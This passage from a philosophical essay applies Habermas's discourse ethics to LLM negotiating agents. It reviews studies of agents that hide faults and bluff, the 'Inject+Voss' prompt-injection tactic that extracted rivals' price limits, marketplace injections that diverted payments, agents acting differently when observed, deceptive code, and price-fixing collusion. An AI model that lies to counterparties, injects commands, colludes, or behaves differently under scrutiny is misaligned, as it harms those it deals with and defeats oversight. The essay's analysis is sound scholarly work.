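Much of this deception consisted of leaving things out. A seller's agent that never mentions the transmission has asserted nothing about it, so it hasn't broken the rule of sincere assertion. Neither has a human seller who leaves a rival dealer's business card on the table. The agent does break the rule if the buyer's agent asks about faults and it answers that there are none. The buyer loses money either way, but only the false answer bears directly on the norm that Habermas and Apel describe.

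*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to testing sincerity in speech. Agents in a game about using up a shared environment announced what they would do next, and the researchers checked each announcement against the agent's next move. The share of false announcements was 44 per cent when the agents had no permission to lie and 65 per cent when they did. Most of the false announcements were bluffs or diversions, and outright betrayal made up at most 2 per cent of all announcements.

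This is close to the functional test of sincerity, which compares what an agent says with the aims it acts on. But an agent may also fail to do what it announced because it changed its plan or lost track of it. The 21-point increase is therefore better evidence of deliberate deception than the 44 per cent figure, because permission to lie should not make an agent lose track of its plans more often.

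Agents can also be fairly candid when they have a reason to hide information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer's agent knew whether demand for its goods was high or low, but the supplier's agent did not. A buyer with high demand can gain by pretending its demand is low, since the supplier will then ask for less. The researchers classified what the buyers' agents were trying to do at each turn. Those with high demand imitated those with low demand at an average rate of only 13.8 per cent, and those with low demand imitated those with high demand at a rate of 1.3 per cent. Buyers with low demand tried to reveal their demand much more often than buyers with high demand, at a rate of 64.7 per cent against 21.9 per cent.

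When buyers' agents moved first, their opening orders also revealed their demand, averaging 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. An earlier game-theoretic model of the same situation had predicted that buyers would truthfully reveal their demand this way, so their doing so doesn't require a norm of sincerity. The suppliers' agents followed the theory less closely. It predicted that they would open with a choice of terms that led each kind of buyer to reveal itself. Instead they proposed about 60 units, roughly the average, and the talks took almost three rounds, when the theory predicted little more than one.

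These claims all concern facts or intentions, but an example in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also involves a claim to rightness. A seller's agent that could accept $1.29 asks for $1.95, about 51 per cent more, and calls this a "fair price". *Used Car Salesbots?* used another language model, which could see both sides' limits, to judge how honest and how credulous the agents were. That model can catch an agent that misstates its limit, but the two limits don't determine what is fair. If the buyer would otherwise pay $2.50 elsewhere, $1.95 could be a reasonable split. If "fair price" suggests a small margin, the seller's agent has misled the buyer; otherwise it has only made a debatable claim. Either way, calling the price fair gives the buyer's agent an opening to ask why it is fair, which naming the figure alone would not have done.

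### Does deception pay?

In *PieArena* (2026), agents that lied more than their counterparts took a slightly larger share of the gains from a deal. The analysis covers 3,270 runs and controls for the scenario and the models involved. Each additional lie per message, relative to the other side, was associated with a share 3.2 percentage points larger. The typical difference in lying was smaller than that, and was associated with a gain of about 1.9 points. Agents with a better reputation than their counterparts took a smaller share, by about 1.8 points for a typical difference in reputation.

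These figures cover only concluded deals, all of which involved several issues and benefited both sides. They exclude lies that made the other agent walk away, so they probably overstate the benefit of lying. They are also correlations. Testing whether the lie itself raised the share would require making otherwise identical agents lie or tell the truth.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, the seller's agent consistently got a higher price when no monitor was checking it for deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), by contrast, bidding agents did not win more often when they deceived more. They deceived heavily without being told to, and put more deception into their bids when the researchers explicitly allowed it.

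The earlier arithmetic about the offer of 70 helps explain the contrast. A single hidden fault is hard for a buyer to detect and changes what the goods are worth, whereas adding exaggeration to an already exaggerated bid gives the listener little reason to revise anything. Deception is therefore profitable in some settings and not in others, and these results don't support a general rate at which AI agents profit from it.

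### Warm agents and ruthless ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on how negotiating agents should talk. It was a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions, called prompts, for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. They all ran on the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came mainly from the prompts. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles, over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and an employment contract.

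The researchers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for warmth and dominance. A warm prompt tells the agent to be friendly and show that it understands the other side's needs, while a dominant one tells it to be firm and press its own interests. A prompt can be both. One of the researchers also scored a sample by hand and got similar results.

Overall, warm agents gained more for themselves, created more value for the two sides together, and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also asked more questions and expressed more gratitude. But most of their advantage came from reaching agreement more often. When negotiations over several issues ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more points in these deals, but lost part of this advantage because their talks broke down more often.

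One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win by ruthless tactics without regard for fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much. This bears only modestly on the norm of freedom from coercion. The tactics failed because the other agents were free to leave and had something to fall back on. In the price negotiations, for example, a used-furniture store would buy or sell the item at a stated price. The same tactics might have worked much better against an agent that stood to lose heavily by leaving. The result shows the value of being able to refuse, but it is little evidence of whether bargainers who hold power over others have any reason to give it up.

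Warmth is also a poor guide to sincerity. The task of "Therapist 2.0" was to build rapport by listening, then use everything it learned to extract as much value as possible. It did both well. If its counterparts believed the sympathy was sincere, the agent was what Habermas would call a concealed strategic speaker. Counting its thank-yous would not have revealed this, because an honest agent that cared about a fair deal could have produced much the same transcript until the last offer.

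Another entry, "Inject+Voss", claimed more value than any other agent by using prompt injection, a method specific to AI. Prompt injection hides commands in a message to get the receiving model to obey them as if they came from its own operator. The agent sent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, ranging from an opening offer to a best and final one. It added that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Counterparts that complied revealed their limits to the agent they were bargaining against.

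The message contains a plain lie and works only if the receiver is candid. But the counterpart mostly followed what it took for an order, rather than weighing a claim and finding it credible, so the case is weaker evidence than it looks that strategic speech depends on sincere speech. A closer human parallel is a forged letter from the principal telling a broker to write down his limits. The forger relies on the broker's obedience and need not care whether he believes anything in the letter. The tactic also bypasses the limited equal standing that bargaining normally requires, because the counterpart gives up the information without deciding whether to share it.

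Agents rated the negotiation afterwards, and "Inject+Voss" ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on these ratings. This hurt its overall result because the organisers counted the other side's satisfaction in the final ranking. Outside the competition, a seller who will never meet the buyer again faces no such penalty.

The participants seem to have taken the results as stronger support for harsh negotiating than they were. Among the 157 who entered both the preliminary and the final round, agents became less warm and more dominant on average after the designers had seen how their agents compared with others.

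### Who gets a hearing

Equal standing in discourse means that anyone may join and everyone may question anything. Most of this is missing when only two agents bargain, so a market with many sellers is a better place to look for it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation developed mainly at Microsoft. Assistant agents acted for customers who wanted, for example, a certain Mexican dish and outdoor seating. Service agents acted for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Assistants could search, send free-text messages to any business, receive proposals and pay.

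Talking helped the customers. In the best case, when each assistant started with the three most suitable businesses, assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got their customers close to the best possible result. To do this, they had to ask about prices and facilities, and the businesses' agents had to give useful answers. Shiakides thinks Habermas overlooked this kind of exchange, in which bargainers ask honest questions to find out what would suit both sides.

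But assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and hardly ever accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Accepting the first proposal does no harm if the others are no better, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why, with most models, customers did worse when assistants received 100 search results instead of three. Customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they had to choose from.

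A business that answered second therefore had little chance to be heard. Nobody coerced it and no rule excluded it, but it lacked the equal chance to contribute that Habermas lists among the presuppositions of argument. The assistants were shopping, not arguing, and a person who buys from the first acceptable seller breaks no norm of discourse. The result matters more for anyone who hopes that markets full of talking agents will come to resemble open debate, since the agents could have questioned every seller but mostly did not.

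Bansal and colleagues also tested how readily assistants believe what they read. In some businesses' descriptions they put false claims, such as a Michelin listing, 50,000 satisfied customers or warnings of food poisoning at competitors, and in other cases they inserted prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them. Prompt injections often made GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send all their payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models were also particularly susceptible to fake credentials and reviews.

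Because the researchers wrote the lies, these results don't show that service agents would lie unprompted, but they do show that some models are far more trusting than others when given the same messages. If sellers' agents can tell which model a buyer uses, they can make false claims only to buyers whose agents believe them. The market would then look honest to buyers with careful agents, while buyers with cheaper ones would lose money to false claims. Neither Habermas's rules nor Nash's equations account for this practical form of unequal standing, because both assume people who can judge a claim about equally well.

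### Do agents change register for an audience?

Two recent studies apply Habermas's categories to language models. Neither involves negotiation, but they deserve a close look because they claim to measure distinctions that the philosophers drew but did not measure.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four agents, all running on GPT-5.2, debate whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. They ran 100 sessions, 20 in each of five conditions, and each session had ten rounds and produced 40 messages. The conditions differed only in the notice about who was watching.

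Covas and Hidalgo Toledo mainly measured the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. They calculated how much this ratio rose between the first round and the last, and also recorded the average message length.

| Notice to the agents | Rise in word variety | Characters per message |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
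| You are under observation and evaluation (no university named) | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI auditing system is evaluating you, and no humans are watching | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing or evaluating you | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not evaluating you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that agents that adapt the form of their speech to the audience, while keeping the content the same, behave as Habermas's strategic actors do, whether or not they have intentions. They call this "functional strategic action". They add that human observers have a stronger effect than an AI observer, and warn that auditors may see atypical behaviour.

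The statistics support much weaker conclusions. The five conditions differ overall, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in word variety is between evaluation by university researchers and a university audience that does not evaluate. The difference between being watched and not being watched, which gives the article its title, is not significant, and the AI-observer condition does not differ significantly from any other. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo acknowledge both points but still base their conclusions on the order of the averages. They also describe the AI-observer condition inconsistently, since an earlier passage presents it as a reworded version of the unobserved one.

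They report a second run with nearly identical averages, which match the first run's to a tenth of a percentage point in three of the four repeated conditions. Sessions varied so much that two independent sets of 20 would normally differ by one or two points, so the close match needs an explanation before it can count as confirmation. The clearer effect, on length, is about 3 per cent.

Even a large and reliable effect on word variety would not show that the agents acted strategically. A teacher explains the same theorem in different words to a class and to a colleague because she wants both to understand. Strategic speakers also adapt to their audience, so adaptation alone doesn't distinguish strategic from communicative action. The agents in the debates also had no private goal and no information to hide, so they had little reason to act strategically. Finally, the type-token ratio depends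 on text length, since shorter texts repeat fewer words. If messages became shorter over the ten rounds, the ratio would rise whether or not the agents were acting strategically.

### Persuasion and "I understand your perspective"

The other study, *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), concerns persuasion. It uses discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. The discussions date from before 2016, so no language model wrote any of them. Dönmez and Falenska took 13,504 posts on social and political questions and had three fairly old models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo) each write a reply to every post. They told each model in the prompt that it had one chance to change the poster's view.

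They then ran classifiers that look for nine "social dimensions" in a text, including knowledge, trust, support, similarity and conflict. They treat these dimensions as signs of illocutionary intent, following an earlier study that connected them with Habermas's theory. Human comments that had earned a delta stood out in two dimensions, with 84 per cent higher odds of conveying knowledge than other comments and 58 per cent higher odds of expressing similarity with the poster. Nearly all the models' texts expressed trust, often in the words that give the study its title, but their odds of conveying knowledge were 47 per cent lower than those of the successful human comments.

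People still preferred the models' arguments. Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with two replies, one that had earned a delta and one written by GPT-3.5-turbo. Three people judged each pair, and in 83 per cent of cases the majority thought the model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind. They were judging what would persuade somebody else, and the original posters never saw the model's replies, so the study doesn't show that a model changed anybody's view.

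Dönmez and Falenska conclude that language models can engage in nuanced communicative action. On Habermas's definitions, their evidence neither supports nor undermines this conclusion, because the classifiers detect whether a text sounds trusting or supportive, not whether its reasons convince anyone. A reply that persuades by sounding supportive, without giving a better reason, would be strategic influence, while a cold-sounding reply could persuade by its evidence. The crowdworkers' preferences don't show which kind of influence occurred, because they were much the same whether or not the competing texts conveyed knowledge. The model also had only one turn, so nobody could ask it to support what it said, and a speaker's willingness to do this when challenged is central to Habermas's account of a validity claim.

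The two studies share a problem that more data would not solve. Measuring wording alone cannot separate communicative action from concealed strategic action, because a lie has to pass for an honest report. The experiments on hidden faults and announced plans do not mention Habermas, but they come closer to his distinction because they compare what an agent says with what it knows or does.

Researchers could test for this distinction using the sale in the running example. The seller's agent would hold an email showing that the offer of 70 had lapsed yesterday, and the buyer's agent would ask whether the offer still stood. Researchers would vary how much the seller stood to lose from the truth and whether anyone could check the answer, then record whether the seller's agent withdrew its claim. An agent that withdrew the claim only when the answer could be checked would be treating honesty as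 a means. One that withdrew it regardless would at least be behaving as a communicative speaker should, even if its developers had simply rewarded it for doing so.

### What such experiments can show

Language models learn to write from human texts, and developers then train many of them to be helpful and honest. When agents thank each other, ask questions or walk away from a bully, they may be reproducing what people do in the same position. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and agents that calculate with probabilities in the same bargaining games. The calculating agents gained the most and made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, while people and language models did about equally well overall. This result is consistent with the idea that language models resemble people more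 than the players in a game theorist's model, though similar totals don't prove that people and language models bargained in the same way.

Agents inherit dishonesty as well as good manners from human writing. That writing is full of hagglers who invent rival buyers, and an agent that bluffs without permission may be imitating them. So it would be a mistake to attribute only the polite transcripts or only the deceptive ones to training and treat the rest as the agents' true nature.

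The fact that agents inherited their habits of argument from people doesn't by itself refute Habermas either. Children also learn from other people how to make and answer claims, and he doesn't think this makes the presuppositions of argument less binding on them. The harder question for his view is whether further training could remove agents' honest habits and leave their ability to argue intact. Experiments on current agents cannot answer that question, which belongs in the discussion of the effects of competition.

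How an agent negotiates also depends on its prompt. Vaccaro and colleagues began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the advice that followed. In pilot tests, agents with this preface followed the participants' instructions much more closely. The competition is therefore good evidence of which instructions work, but weak evidence of what the model would do without them. Similarly, if a seller's agent hides a fault when its instructions mention only the price, part of the explanation is that honesty would have worked against the goal it was given. Software can restrict an agent's choices even more. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a tournament that includes nine language models, the program enforces rules on which offers are legal and in which direction they may move, so an agent's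 compliance with those rules is no evidence of which norms it accepts.

The tests also differed from real sales. The deals were invented, nobody lost money, and most agents met each counterpart only once. Bansal and colleagues note that neither the agents nor the market in their simulation could learn from earlier transactions, so a restaurant that lied about its credentials kept its customers. Repeated dealings might make agents more honest, but real profits might lead firms to write less scrupulous prompts than researchers do. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo are right that models may behave differently under observation, though their data hardly establish it. A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it treats the test as a game that allows bluffing.

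Several of these studies also use one language model to judge another. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this approach for satisfaction ratings and found a correlation of 0.58 between those given by AI agents and by people, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Judging whether a statement was deceptive is harder, because the answer often depends on what the other side could reasonably take the statement to mean.

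Better experiments could fix many of these problems, but they could not show whether agents *must presuppose* the norms of argument. The sellers that hid the fault and the agent that promised not to look at the answers all presented themselves as honest. Habermas's view that liars are committed to sincerity and Steinhoff's view that they merely need others to believe them both predict this, so the transcripts cannot show which is right. They do rule out the stronger claim that agents must *observe* the norm of sincerity to bargain in a human language, because these agents broke it and still reached agreements, sometimes getting a better price.

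## Could AI agents coordinate without arguing?

Habermas argues that people cannot avoid the norms of argument because, as an empirical matter, human societies have no substitute for language. This conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the unavoidability thesis, may therefore be true of people but not of AI agents.

*Juergen Habermas and the Thesis of Unavoidability* (1986), a Princeton dissertation, describes the thesis more broadly, as covering speakers of any language. That would include an agent that haggles in English, if such an agent counts as a speaker. But the premise supports only a narrower claim about speakers who have no substitute for talking. An agent with a good substitute could talk only when that was convenient.

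Part of the premise is about how a society passes on its culture. Children learn to live with others by talking to them. An AI model learns from texts in which people argued, but once it is trained, a developer can make a thousand copies of the file without any conversation.

The rest concerns coordination, for which Habermas himself allowed substitutes. He called money and administrative power "steering media", meaning that they coordinate people without requiring them to agree on reasons. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, though they never discuss who needs it most. Habermas thought such systems handle coordination that people could not manage by talking, but that they must still be anchored in everyday life, where people do talk. Hans Joas objected that every sphere of action, including the economy, contains many types of action. People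 in firms also explain, complain and persuade. A market of AI agents might therefore come closer to Habermas's picture of coordination without norms than any human market has.

### Deposits, auctions and proofs

Suppose the two agents have settled on a price of 62. The seller could still send worn goods, or the buyer could fail to pay. With escrow, the buyer pays the 62 to a third party, which passes it on when the goods arrive. An automatically enforced contract, often called a smart contract, is a program that does the same job. It holds the money and releases it when a stated condition is met, such as a courier's scan at the buyer's door. Neither agent has to believe the other's promise, but both have to trust the third party, or the courier and whoever wrote the program, who have less to gain from cheating.

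It does not address the earlier claim that another buyer had offered 70, but a different procedure could make that claim unnecessary. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the buyer's agent does best to bid what the goods are worth to its principal, which is 100. If a rival bids 70, the buyer's agent pays 70, and if nobody else bids, it pays the seller's minimum. The seller's agent never has to mention another buyer. It could still enter a false bid of 90, so someone has to check who the bidders are, which is easier than judging whether a speaker is sincere.

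Where a claim is still needed, an agent may be able to prove it. For example, a buyer's agent that proves its authority to pay 62 doesn't have to convince the seller's agent that it is sincere, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The seller's agent can therefore accept the claim of authority without accepting the claim of sincerity, whereas on Habermas's account a hearer accepts such claims together.

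Habermas could reply that checking a proof is the clearest case of accepting a claim for a reason. That is true, but the check doesn't depend on sincerity or equal standing, since an agent with no right to ask questions could do it as well as anyone. Proof only works, however, for statements defined precisely enough to compute, using data that both sides accept. It can show that the mandate covers 62, but not that 62 is a fair price.

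### A program that cooperates with its copy

Agents might also be able to show each other what they will do. Suppose there is no escrow, and each side decides whether to carry out the deal (cooperate) or cheat (defect) without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

| | Buyer's agent cooperates | Buyer's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
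| Seller's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if the other defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. If they deal only once, both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. A promise to cooperate would be cheap talk, since making or breaking it wouldn't change the payoffs.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both sides submit it, each gets 3. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's program defects and the seller gets at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even in a single encounter. The programs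 make no promises, and neither side has to trust the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to work by R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard in the 1980s.

Reading each other's code lets agents make an arrangement stable, but they still have to choose one. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that programs can stabilise any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, which is 1 here. For example, both might submit a program that always cooperates when it acts for the seller and defects half the time when it acts for the buyer. The seller then averages 1.5 and the buyer 4. The seller would like better terms, but it gets no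 more than 1 if it changes its program. The agents therefore have to settle on a program before submitting anything, and their interests conflict.

Exact copying is also brittle. If two communities write slightly different versions of the program, the versions will defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls such equilibria "extremely fragile" for this reason. The same happens if one agent's program is in C++ and the other's in Python, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

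Better programs examine what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. One design searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will both find the proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Another design cooperates with a small probability, say 1 in 20, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until a random draw ends the chain with cooperation and every program in the chain copies that. A program that always defects would average 1.2 against this design (5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95), less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

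Oesterheld proved that, given suitable settings, four programs built on these different principles all cooperate with each other, so their developers would not need to agree on a design in advance. The programs would still need to be able to run or analyse each other's code, and the developers would need to mean the same thing by "cooperate".

These results assume that the code an agent reads is the code that will act. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other. If both players can always change what their programs will do without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are those of the original game, and both defect. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because an agent can pass every test and behave differently in the real sale. Most negotiating agents are hard to inspect in any other way, because their conduct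 depends on a large neural network and on private instructions, which a seller has good reason to keep secret.

A more practical arrangement is for agents to write short programs that act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and descriptive class names were removed, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled.

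Whether that is accurate enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose an agent cooperates with any program it judges to be cooperative, and judges correctly with probability *p*. A program that cooperates with this agent earns 3*p* on average, and one that defects earns 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, so cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An accuracy of 88 per cent would be enough if it held for programs written to fool the reader, but this test didn't include any. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write their own programs, the agents instructed to deceive wrote code designed to mislead, which the others rarely did. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also relies on language models as approximate interpreters of code. A model used this way has to judge whether the code is what it seems, much as a listener judges a speaker.

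### Sharing internal states

Language models can also exchange information without putting it into words. As a model reads a text, each of its layers stores intermediate results for each piece of the text. This store, called the key-value cache, holds more information than the sentences the model then writes. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) converts one model's cache into a form that another model can use. Pairs of models connected this way answered about 3 to 5 per cent more accurately than pairs that exchanged text, and 2.5 times as fast.

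Copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned conversion, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). One exception is *Think Before You Speak* (2026), which transfers caches without any training between models whose caches have the same dimensions, such as two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), each model holds evidence that the other lacks, which is closer to the position of a buyer and a seller. The paper also notes that current multi-agent systems coordinate only through natural language. *Draft-KV* (2026) raises the question of whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache arrives. This matters for all these methods because, if it doesn't, the receiver has gained something other than information from the cache.

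For models working on a shared task, exchanging caches could replace much of their talk. It is much less promising between a seller and a buyer. A cache depends on what the sending model has read, so a seller could have its agent read a forged email offering 70 and send the resulting cache. The cache would accurately record what the agent had read, even though the offer was fake. An honest cache might reveal the seller's limit along with the offer. Accepting any cache would also be risky for the buyer's agent. The agent can reject a claim it reads in a sentence, but another model's cache becomes part of the state from which it produces its next answer, so a hostile cache might work like a prompt injection.

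It is also unclear whether exchanging caches would replace argument or be another form of it. If the buyer's agent could question the cache, compare it with other evidence and reject it, the two agents would still be giving and assessing reasons, even if no human could follow them. If the cache simply shifted the agent's estimate of the goods, the agent would not have revised its reasons in Kettner's sense.

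### What the contract leaves open

A defender of Habermas can reply that all these substitutes work only within limits, and that someone has to argue to set, interpret and sometimes change those limits. But some of this work requires only more bargaining.

No contract covers everything. Suppose the goods arrive on time, but a new safety rule that neither side foresaw means the buyer cannot use half of them. The courier scans the parcel and the program releases the payment of 62. Economists who study incomplete contracts, notably Oliver Hart, have considered what happens if one party has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and the two can then renegotiate. If the seller has this right, the buyer's agent must offer something in return for a refund. The result may be unfair, and fear of it may discourage the buyer from signing, but neither agent has to convince the other of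 what is right.

Disputes about what a term means are harder to handle this way. In *Frigaliment* v. *B.N.S.* (1960), a Swiss company had ordered "chicken" from a New York seller, expecting young birds for frying, and received older ones fit for stewing. Judge Henry Friendly considered the parties' messages, trade usage, government regulations and market prices, and decided the buyer had not proved its narrower meaning. The question was what the two companies had agreed, and neither could change the answer by offering more money. If agents reopened bargaining whenever a term was unclear, a contract for "chicken" or a "firm offer" would give them little protection.

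Someone therefore has to interpret the contract, but the agents don't have to do it themselves. They could appoint an arbitrator in advance and accept its ruling without hearing its reasons. The arbitrator could even be a model trained to predict how courts would decide, though its predictions would depend on reasons that judges had weighed in earlier cases and might be unreliable for a new kind of dispute. A coin toss would also end the dispute, but without interpreting the contract.

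The agents also need to share an arbitrator, an escrow service and a language for their programs. Tennenholtz, for example, assumes that the players use an "agreed-upon" programming language. Agents can come to share these things without argument, which ends the apparent regress of having to agree first on how to agree. Lewis showed that conventions can arise from precedent, and language-model agents have settled on shared names without discussing them. The owner of a trading platform can also impose a protocol on everyone who wants to trade there, or the parties can bargain over one. None of these methods can establish that the protocol is justified. A buyer may reasonably ask why the seller should have the right to fill every gap in the contract, even if that arrangement is stable.

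The strongest part of the reply is Kettner's claim that people have no equivalent of argument for settling which reasons are good. He qualifies this with "as far as we know", but a counterexample is hard to imagine, since anyone who proposed another method would have to give reasons for it. His claim is therefore safer than Habermas's premise, which is a report of experience. It also covers less, because it concerns only those who want to know which reasons are good.

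Suppose the goods spoil, and the agents disagree about whether the seller packed them badly or the buyer stored them badly. They could bargain and split the loss without finding the cause. That may be sensible if they will never trade again, but otherwise both would benefit from knowing the cause, and they could put a temperature sensor in the next crate. The sensor would replace a lot of talk, but someone would still have to judge whether its readings answer the question. One agent could do this alone if it had all the evidence and the other accepted its verdict. If each holds part of the evidence and neither will defer to the other, they have to test each other's reasons, in words or in some other form. Even then, the argument needs only the weak form of communicative action, since the agents can agree on what spoiled the goods without sharing any idea of fairness.

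### Where argument still seems necessary

Habermas's premise thus fails for much of the coordination in a market, which agents can manage without discourse. They can match names and delivery times by convention. They can exchange goods for money through escrow if a scanner or a signature can confirm what each side has done, and they can divide the gains by bargaining. If they can read the programs that will act for them, they can also keep commitments that would otherwise be too tempting to break. Copies that serve the same principal may be able to pool what they know without conversation.

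Argument seems necessary when the parties want to know something they cannot learn by bargaining, such as what caused a loss, what a contract meant or whether a rule is acceptable to the people it affects. Agents can leave many of these questions to people. The human society around the market would then still depend on argument, as Habermas thought, even if the agents did not. An agent with no interest in the answer can also opt out, as it can from any other argument.

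An episode from 2016 shows how such questions can return even when enforcement is automatic. Someone exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around 50 million dollars. Some users argued that the result should stand because the program had run exactly as written. Others argued that investors had never agreed to such an outcome. After weeks of debate, most users switched to a version of the software that reversed the loss, while a minority kept the original, which survives as a separate network called Ethereum Classic. The code could not settle whether people ought to accept the result, and the debate did not fully settle it either.

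An arrangement may also affect people who have no part in it. Suppose two sellers' agents can read each other's programs, and "cooperate" means keeping the price at 80 when competition would bring it down to 62. Tennenholtz's program would make this arrangement stable without any discussion between the agents. Both sellers would be better off, and neither would have a reason to leave. Their customers would pay 18 more, and the arrangement's stability would not give them a reason to accept that.

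## Would competition among AI agents preserve honest speech?

Today's negotiating agents learned most of their habits of speech, good and bad, from human writing. Competition may shape the habits of later agents more than human writing does. Honest speech will survive that competition only if it helps agents succeed, or if someone makes it one of the criteria for success.

### What selection acts on

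In reward training, a developer has an agent negotiate thousands of times while a program strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores. If the score is the sale price, the program strengthens the tendency to invent a rival bidder as much as the tendency to describe the goods truthfully, provided both raised the price equally.

Users' choices between agents are also a form of selection. A seller who compares two agents will look at the prices they obtained and rarely read their messages. He wants his agent to be truthful with *him*, but the buyers bear the loss when it lies to them. Firms then copy the model and instructions of an agent that does well, and some agents rewrite their own instructions after losing a deal.

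Competition selects agents by their results. Whether it favours honesty depends on how often hearers believe what they are told and on what happens to agents caught lying.

### When trusting pays and when lying pays

Two small calculations with invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a hearer who acts on a message gains *g* if it is true and loses *l* if it is false, compared with ignoring it. If a share *p* of such messages are lies, acting on them is worthwhile on average only while

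*p* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

With *g* = 1 and *l* = 4, the hearer should stop trusting once 20 per cent of the messages are lies. The limit was much higher, about 76 per cent, in the earlier case of the offer of 70.

For the speaker, suppose a lie gains *t* at once, others detect it with probability *d*, and detection costs the speaker future trade worth *F*. The lie pays only if

*t* > *dF*.

If an agent gains 3 from a lie and would lose trade worth 20 if caught, it gains on average by lying as long as the chance of detection is below 15 per cent.

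The two conditions affect each other. At a 10 per cent chance of detection, a liar loses 2 on average and gains 3 if the hearer believes the lie, so lies spread. Once lies exceed a fifth of all messages, hearers do better to stop believing what they are told. If the platform can expose even lies that nobody believed, a liar then loses 2 on average and gains nothing, so lying becomes rarer and trust recovers. The two effects balance when a fifth of messages are lies and two-thirds of hearers believe them, because the average gain from a lie is then also 2. A real market might swing around that point without settling. Competition could therefore preserve a good deal of honest speech, along with a steady supply of lies that depend on it.

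AI agents could have much less or much more to lose from being caught lying than human traders do, depending on who controls the agents' identities. A human broker has one name and one career. A firm can retire an agent that buyers have caught lying and relaunch it under another name, which brings *F* close to zero. But if a thousand copies trade under one name and buyers' agents share their records, all of the copies could lose their trade over a single exposed lie.

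### Peacocks, sparrows and used cars

Biologists have long asked why animals don't deceive one another more. The simplest explanation is common interest, as with the sexton and Paul Revere. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals between animals with conflicting interests stay honest because they burden the signaler. For example, only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail.

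Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signalling honestly need not harm the signaller. In their simplest model, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one without harm, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality, because the penalty it would face deters it from exaggerating. Lachmann and colleagues proved that less drastic penalties can have almost the same effect, as long as the penalty rises steeply once a signal exceeds the truth.

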